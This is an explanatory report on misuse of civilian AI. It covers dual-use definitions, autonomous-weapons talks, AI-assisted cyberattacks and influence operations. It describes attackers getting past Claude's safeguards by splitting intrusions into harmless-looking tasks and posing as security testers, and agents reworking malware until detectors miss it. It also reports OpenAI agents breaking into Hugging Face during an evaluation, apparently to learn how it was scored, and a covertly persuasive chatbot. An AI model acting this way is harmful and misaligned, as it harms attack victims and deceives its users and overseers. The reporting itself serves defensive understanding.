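# Misuse of Civilian AI as a Security Threat, and How Autonomous Systems Are Defined

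## What is misuse of civilian AI, and what has autonomy to do with it?

Civilian AI is artificial intelligence that people research, build or sell for non-military purposes, regardless of who uses it. Chatbots, coding assistants, drug-discovery software and the tracking feature in a camera drone are all examples. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would find harmful. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) describe several cases in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One is an AI-generated recording that surfaced days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Others include criminals who used a commercial AI model to run parts of an extortion campaign, and armed forces that adopted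 consumer drones against the manufacturer's stated wishes.

Many of the newer cases involve general-purpose models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for AI that can perform many different tasks rather than specialising in one. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. These models consist mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine a model's output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off customers. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input.

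### Dual-use, narrow and broad

A technology with harmful as well as legitimate uses is often called dual-use, but the term has two senses. Arms-control and export-control officials usually mean that a technology has both civilian and military applications. The broader sense covers any technology with a beneficial purpose and a harmful one. In the standard discussion, *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009), the philosopher of science John Forge describes the broad sense as a primary purpose that is "good (or at least not bad)" and a secondary, bad use that the developers did not intend. Only the broad sense fits misuse of AI, which includes non-military acts such as faking a recording of a politician or stealing medical records.

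The broad sense covers nearly everything, even scissors, since they can be used to stab people. Forge therefore considers actual circumstances instead of bare possibility. On this view, knowledge is dual-use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon. An object is dual-use if there is a sufficiently great threat that someone will build it into an improvised weapon. In neither case can weapons be the primary purpose. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, qualifies where bomb-makers are active, and Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply for that reason. An item's status can therefore change with time and place. Forge gives the example of scissors, which are dual-use between the airport security screen and the exit from baggage claim.

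This definition fits AI only in part, because it concerns weapons and so excludes election deepfakes. But Forge also observes that a lapse in controlling an object need not be permanent, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be taken back once it spreads. Open weights seem more like knowledge than like fertiliser, since a government can tighten future sales of ammonium nitrate but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, meaning the measures a developer builds in to prevent or detect misuse. In an essay for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) writes that control is also difficult because companies guard their code as proprietary and people with the skill to repurpose AI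 live all over the world.

Some scholars would drop the term "dual use". *The limits of dual use*, an article about neuroscience, calls the term "limiting and misleading" because it presumes a clean line between civilian and military domains that no longer exists. The article recommends that regulators name specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and military affairs. This seems right for AI too. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) calls AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", which is true but too broad to help a regulator much. It is more useful to know which harmful task a system helps with, and how much.

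### Misuse, accident and structural risk

AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes misuse from accidents and from what it calls structural risk. A fraudster who sends out deepfakes to trick people into revealing passwords is misusing AI. If a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes, that is an accident, because the system behaved in a way nobody intended. Structural risk can arise without anyone misusing AI or any system malfunctioning. For example, if AI made it much easier to track an opponent's missile submarines, a nuclear state that feared for its ability to retaliate might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. War could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

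The boundaries between misuse and other AI risks are porous, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Competitive pressure can also contribute to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management, and a model released in haste is presumably easier to abuse. A policy that addresses only the abuser's motives and access will miss that part of the cause.

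The definition of misuse also depends on what the makers wanted. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, opposes any weaponization of its products, but according to SIPRI, fighters have used them on a massive scale, above all in the war in Ukraine. By DJI's standard, soldiers on both sides of that war are misusing its drones, including those defending their country. Brundage and colleagues instead take the victim's point of view and count a practice as malicious if it is intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A use can be malicious by this standard and still be what the maker intended, as when a company sells a government a surveillance system for tracking dissidents.

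### Three claims about AI and old threats

Fraud, sabotage, propaganda and bombings are all older than computers, but the SIPRI report gives three reasons why AI could make them worse: it lowers the skill that an attack requires, it lets attackers operate at a larger scale, and it may open new ways to inflict harm. Brundage and colleagues made much the same case in 2018. These claims need testing, and the evidence for them varies by type of misuse.

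The claim about skill is the most intuitive, since someone who cannot program can ask a language model for code, and someone who does not speak the victim's language can still send a fluent message. But a search engine, a tutorial or a hired specialist can also make up for missing skill. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with AI than with the other means available. Researchers measure it by giving some participants an AI model and comparing them with a baseline group, which may have ordinary internet access. Skill may not be the main obstacle, however. According to the SIPRI report, biosecurity experts tend to answer warnings about AI and biological weapons by pointing to the attacker's intent, capabilities and money, and to past state programmes in which such weapons were neither easy nor cheap to produce.

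Brundage and colleagues make a more exact argument about scale. They call an AI system efficient if, once trained, it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete the task many more times. One example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract information or money. Bulk phishing is cheap but rarely works on any given recipient. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one victim and tailors a message to them, works better but takes skilled labour each time. An attacker with limited staff therefore has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few well. Software that does both the research and the writing weakens that trade-off, and can make it worthwhile to attack people who previously would have taken too much effort. Sending more messages does not necessarily produce more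 victims, however, because spam filters improve too and much of what an attacker sends will go unread.

New means of harm are harder to identify, because whether something counts as new depends partly on how it is described. Brundage and colleagues mention synthetic voices that pass for real people, and swarms of drones whose flight paths no human team could choose individually. They also mention Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, as a case where human control was infeasible because it had to work on computers with no outside connection, where it could not receive commands. But Stuxnet did this with conventional programming. The SIPRI report gives the example of an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. According to ORF, the model suggested 40,000 in six hours. No chemist could match that pace, but producing a weapon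 from such a list would take further work.

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, though they cautioned that an outsider might not be able to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. Expert opinion on how much AI adds to such misuse depends partly on the experts' field. In a poll for the SIPRI report, specialists from government, universities, civil society and industry generally saw the most pressing risks in politics, but more of them judged generative AI to be transformative in the digital domain than in any other. In discussion, AI researchers stressed what the technology newly made possible, while specialists in a given threat compared it with earlier technologies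 and were less impressed.

### Where autonomy comes in

In its simplest sense, autonomy is a system's ability to perform a given function without human intervention. Engineers, armed forces and diplomats disagree about what else it requires. Autonomy matters to misuse because a hostile user no longer needs a skilled person for each step that a tool performs by itself.

Drones show this most clearly. Someone who steers a drone by hand needs practice, can usually manage only one at a time, and depends on a radio link that can be jammed. These constraints are weaker if the drone navigates and follows a target on its own. Brundage and colleagues note that an autonomous drone for delivering packages need not differ much from one for delivering explosives, and they foresaw a single person launching many at once. They also suggest that autonomy could make people more willing to attack by distancing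 them from their victims. Their evidence for this is indirect, namely that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

The same applies to software. In the August 2025 extortion case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed, criminals used its model Claude to select data to steal, set ransom amounts and write the threatening notes. The SIPRI report describes the case as worrying because such an operation would otherwise have required more people and technical resources.

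But plenty of misuse needs hardly any autonomy. Whoever made the Slovak recording needed AI only to generate a voice. A person probably chose to release it just after the parties had entered a mandatory pre-election silence, and that timing accounted for much of its effect. A model that explains a laboratory procedure to a would-be poisoner is only answering questions, and the poisoner still has to do everything else. Autonomy is therefore a poor general measure of danger, though it is a better one for cyberattacks and drones than for propaganda or advice on weapons.

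Autonomy matters in law for a different reason. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, but special rules on autonomous weapons would apply only to systems that fit their definition. States have been discussing such rules in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The group's draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), covers weapons combined with technology that lets them "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening at any of those stages. Under that wording, a converted camera drone that a soldier steers into a truck is not covered. The same drone could be covered if it had software that finds and strikes trucks by itself, even if the soldier specified beforehand what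 kind of target to look for. A chatbot that runs a propaganda campaign would not be covered, however little supervision it needed.

### Two separate debates

Work on the misuse of civilian AI and diplomacy on autonomous weapons developed largely separately. The CCW talks began in 2014. The report by Brundage and 25 co-authors came out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, which brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report looks at most five years ahead and divides the threats into digital, physical and political ones, a division later writers have kept. According to the SIPRI report, the CCW debates stayed focused on military AI, while the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded the weaponization of civilian AI because military uses were outside their scope.

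In early 2023, SIPRI and UNODA began a joint three-year project on this gap, funded by the European Union. They consulted more than 200 experts, and their November 2025 report recommends responsible innovation, which means identifying and reducing a technology's risks during research and development. The weapons talks continued separately. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. In November, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia, states settled for a weaker agreement that left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

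## How are civilian AI tools used in cyberattacks and espionage?

Most intrusions into computer systems follow the same few stages. The attackers choose a victim and survey its systems from outside. They look for a weakness, such as a software flaw or an employee who might give up a password, and use it to get in. Once inside, they usually collect more passwords to move from machine to machine until they reach valuable data. They copy it and then sell it, hand it to an intelligence service, or threaten to publish it unless the victim pays.

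Across the documented cases, AI has performed every technical stage of an attack, while people mostly still choose the targets, decide how to profit and check the results. But most attackers use AI for much less than a whole intrusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69% had asked Claude to help develop tools for an attack, mainly malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already broken into. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly reports that hostile users, like ordinary users, most often want help with research and troubleshooting.

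### Two campaigns from 2025

The extortion campaign that SIPRI found worrying comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). According to Anthropic, a single criminal used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, helped during live break-ins, reworked malware that security software had caught, and sorted the stolen files. The attacker threatened to publish victims' files rather than lock them, as ordinary ransomware does. Claude analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom, and the amounts demanded ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic gives no percentage for the AI's share of the work and does not say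 whether anyone paid.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a more automated operation, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. The operators built software in which Claude split an attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other copies of itself. Each task looked harmless in isolation, and the operators told the model they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

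Anthropic estimates that AI performed 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and using that code to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. The 80 to 90% figure measures effort, so it gives little weight to the most consequential decisions, such as whether to break into a government agency, which a person may make in ten minutes.

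Claude also made errors, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group's tools were ordinary, mostly open-source programs that security professionals use for testing. Guru and colleagues still gave the group 100 out of 100 on their risk scale, although dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many techniques. They attributed the difference to scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and links one task to the next.

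### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are its main cyber cases.

| Actor | Targets | What AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group with apparent links to state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware and sorted stolen data, while a person made each targeting decision | Email from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 national identity records and the software kit for a drone's vision system |
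| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for software flaws around the clock and divided work among parallel agents | More than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, plus student and citizen records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion collective | Many companies; one breach exposed about 200 of the victim's customers | Nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft of login tokens from more than 40 corporate cloud accounts | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, which the group used to demand a ransom |
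| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | Tested and attacked web applications without supervision | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, priced at $1.5–2.5 million; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties, media and think tanks | Coordinated reconnaissance and code review, and helped write a new exploit | Access to at least 14 organisations and a site for looking up members of a political movement by name |

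The clearest example of what automation adds is the Russian-speaking group's use of AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. Security software recognises known malware by its features, so an attacker whose tool is identified normally has to spend time building another. The group's agents watched for these detections, and when a security product flagged a program, they altered and retested it until nothing flagged it. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get around such detections faster than defenders can develop and install them.

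The hacktivist's campaign is striking because one person carried it out alone. The hacktivist ran the attacks for a month on stolen API keys, which let a company's software use a paid AI service. When an attacker uses stolen keys, the victim gets the bill and the attacker's activity looks like the victim's. Several ShinyHunters affiliates similarly switched their attacks to a victim's keys as soon as they found them.

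More autonomous operations did not reliably cause more harm. Some ran for hours or days with little supervision, but Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. It treats autonomy and severity as separate because automation makes an operation faster and cheaper, but the damage depends on many other things, presumably including whose data the attacker reaches.

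In November, Google disclosed what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system watches for updates to widely used software and compares the code before and after each one. It uses the differences to infer which flaw the vendor has just fixed, then writes and launches an attack on computers that lack the update. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, but named no group or state. People built and started the system, but unlike the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, they did not have to approve each attack.

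The case also differs from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That break-in was an accident rather than misuse, since no hostile user directed the agents and the independent evaluator METR found in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### How other investigators' findings compare

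Google's reports show a similar progression. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to work faster and were deploying new kinds of malware that used AI while running. The May 2026 edition described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented that.

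In the zero-day case, Google inferred AI's involvement from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it had no record of their requests. The style is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

In its third-quarter report, Google described a financially motivated attacker whose AI agents built and launched a mass password theft in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, told ITPro in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every threat actor could be presumed to use AI in some capacity. His claim is compatible with the finding that most use is mundane, because it covers attackers who ask a chatbot to fix a script as well as those who hand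 over the whole operation.

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report OpenAI published in October 2025, concluded that hostile users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. Anthropic published its espionage case the following month and called it a fundamental shift. The two assessments are closer than they sound, because Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, but one person could now do more of this at once.

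Governments and security companies have also begun to report cases. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Indian authorities warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business procedures to trigger payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

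TrendAI and Microsoft have separately linked intrusions to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News reported TrendAI's findings in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Microsoft connected the tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the attacker accessed subscriber records and planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

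### What developers' threat reports can prove

A developer that hosts its own model can see what a user asked for and how the model responded. When Anthropic reports that Claude analysed stolen bank records, for example, it is describing activity in its own logs. Investigators working from the victim's side usually have weaker evidence of AI's role, because code written by a person and code written by a model may look alike.

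Anthropic's logs cover only what people do with Claude, so it cannot follow an attacker who switches to another company's model or to an open-weight model on a private computer. It may also not learn what happened to the stolen data. Most importantly, it cannot tell from the logs whether the same attacker would have succeeded without AI. In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helped by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparable group of attackers working without a model.

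The published cases also may not be representative. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify them. The share of these accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign of growing danger but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their scores measure how concerning an account's activity was and do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

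A developer that reports a dangerous misuse of its model also advertises how capable the model is, and may strengthen the case for rules that favor it over its competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of this over its November 2025 report, writing on X that the company was frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Even if he was right about the motive, that would not make the report false. Disclosure also has a downside for the company, because it tells customers and regulators that its safeguards failed.

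Security researchers raised more specific objections. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), by Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others compared the advance to older hacking toolkits, which were useful but did not transform what attackers could achieve. Goodin also noted that few of the attempted breaches succeeded. Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's report because it named no victims and included no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used.

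Anthropic corrected one error in its announcement, which had given the rate as thousands of requests per second instead of thousands in total, often several per second. Its September 2026 report does more to meet the complaint about evidence by listing addresses and domains for several of the groups. In July, Microsoft had already described the method the Russian-speaking group used to reach hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi systems, which supports part of the report. But The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims still could not be verified.

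*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger that had collected 289 reported attacks by 17 November, is the best available check on any single company. It rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. It also classifies 25 of the attacks as run by AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as carried out by a person with AI assistance. The share classified as autonomous or semi-autonomous rose from 13 of 80 attacks in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026.

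But a case can count as "confirmed" because the model's developer vouched for it, and only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The compilers also warn that they are counting reports, not events. A rise this steep probably reflects a real change, but the data don't show how much of it comes from investigators looking harder. The ledger lists 25 attacks that AI ran alone, while Google believed its November case was the first of its kind, so the two evidently define such attacks differently.

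### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The argument that AI favours attackers rests mainly on speed. When a company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then target anyone who has not installed it. This used to take a specialist, which gave administrators some time to install the patch. A system like the one Google found removes much of that delay. AI also lowers the cost of attacks, which exposes organisations that were once too obscure to be worth attacking. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Those figures fit the argument, but they do not show that AI found the flaws.

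Defenders can use the same AI abilities, and they have some advantages over attackers. They have access to their own source code and can search it for flaws before releasing it. Google already uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and a tool called CodeMender to repair them. Anthropic says it continues to release capable models because the skills that help an intruder are also crucial for defence. Its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the espionage campaign. According to Google, the new automated attack tools are faster but less stealthy, and they leave plenty of traces. Most of the attacks still exploit stolen passwords and neglected updates, so familiar precautions continue to work against them.

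Whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage probably depends more on how quickly repairs reach vulnerable computers than on who finds flaws faster. A large software company can find a flaw, fix it and update its own servers before anyone else knows about it. A small hospital with old equipment cannot do this, so AI that speeds up the discovery of flaws may leave it worse off even if defenders find most of them.

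In October 2026, two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers found them before attackers did, in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were repaired, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

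PHP's developers released the fixes on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no known mass exploitation in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders seem to have acted in time to prevent mass exploitation, but they took some of the world's best-known websites partly offline to do so.

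## How is AI used for influence operations and surveillance, and does it work?

The evidence so far suggests that AI has made influence operations easier to run without making them much more effective. The evidence that AI helps with surveillance is stronger. An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. It is harder to tell whether one has worked than whether a hacker has stolen a company's files, because few people can say exactly why they changed their minds.

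### What AI does in an influence operation

A covert influence campaign needs people to write posts in the audience's language, run false accounts and report to whoever is paying. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that used ChatGPT for nearly all of these tasks. The operators invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants who supported an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and used the model to polish their internal work reports.

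AI can also help one writer pose as many different people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The cluster translated and wrote material both for Rybar's own channels and for X and Telegram accounts with no visible connection to it. Sometimes the operator generated a batch of short comments, and accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world then posted them.

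Voice cloning imitates a particular person's speech from recordings. Politicians and journalists are easy to imitate because so many recordings of them are public.

People have worried about messages tailored to individuals since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political advertising. A language model can rewrite one argument for thousands of readers at almost no cost, but tailoring may not make it much more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) discusses a study in which more than 42,000 people in the UK talked about politics with 19 models. Adapting the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference, while including more facts made the models more persuasive.

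### The Slovak recording of 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a short video began to circulate online. It seemed to be a recording of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, talking about rigging the vote. The conversation never took place, and the video paired a still image of the two with poor-quality synthetic speech and subtitles.

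*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how the deepfake spread. At 12:05 p.m., Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account, beyond which it could not be traced. At about 3 p.m., Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew about 50,000 views. Police published a warning about an hour later, and the news agency AFP followed with a fact-check shortly before 10 p.m. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 for one Instagram post. Harabin's Telegram post reached another 13,000 people.

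The video appeared as Slovakia entered its pre-election silence, when the media may not discuss election matters. The silence made it harder for journalists to rebut the video, but it did not stop the police or fact-checkers from doing so.

Many commentators suspected Russia. At 11:43 that morning, a Russian state news agency had carried a statement from Russia's foreign intelligence service accusing the United States of trying to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia. Harabin made a similar accusation on Russian state television the next day. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities between the Russian statement and the video but could not prove a connection. Two years later, SIPRI wrote that nobody had firmly established that Russia helped make the recording. The timing is suspicious, but Slovak parties had already been campaigning on fears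 of a rigged vote, so a local author would also have had reason to choose this theme.

Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won the election, and some newspapers asked whether a deepfake recording had swung it. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, consider that explanation too simple. Pro-Kremlin outlets had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. The exit polls that put Šimečka ahead were probably wrong because distrustful Fico supporters avoided pollsters. Exit polls also question people who have just voted, by which time the recording would already have had its effect, so a gap between those polls and the result is not evidence that the recording changed votes.

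The vote count also makes it unlikely that the recording changed which party came first. Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about five percentage points, or almost 150,000 votes, and the recording's known views total roughly the same number. Even if every view came from a different voter, about half of those viewers would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to change the result. The recording may have had a smaller effect or deepened distrust of elections, but nobody has measured either.

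### State-linked operations in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. Many operations score low. For example, OpenAI put a China-linked cluster it called "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category because the cluster was active on only one platform and its posts showed no sign of spreading further.

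In October 2026, OpenAI reported a much more successful case in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. A Russian group had set up a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and appeared to control it through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The group mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of its work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. In the scale's original version, Category 5 meant that celebrities had amplified the material.

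But AI wrote little of what this operation published. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents. Much of the center's published material seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operation's credibility came largely from these employees' work, which a chatbot cannot easily replace.

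The October report also covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. That number does not show how many people read or believed the articles. Operators' own claims of success are even weaker evidence, since they have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

In its February report, OpenAI describes a campaign it named "Fish Food". Some of the campaign's AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. Since the same model had written them all, OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

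### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Influence depends on persuasion as well as reach, and experiments can test whether people who receive a message change their minds. The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covered 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, except ordinary online workers, whose bonus was £10.

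| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

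The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, which is worrying because a propagandist has no reason to make a model tell the truth.

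Persuasion also affected how much people donated. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of two points from one conversation could still matter in a close election if a campaign achieved it with enough voters. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

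In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

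This is good evidence that a biased chatbot will not covertly change its users' minds, at least on the kind of issue tested. But the covert chatbot could argue its position only when the topic came up, so the result depends on how often that happened as well as on how persuasive the chatbot was. A chatbot that steered conversations towards politics would have more opportunities, though users might notice. The study also applies only when someone controls a chatbot that people already use, whereas most foreign propagandists have to find an audience first.

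### Why the effect shrinks outside experiments

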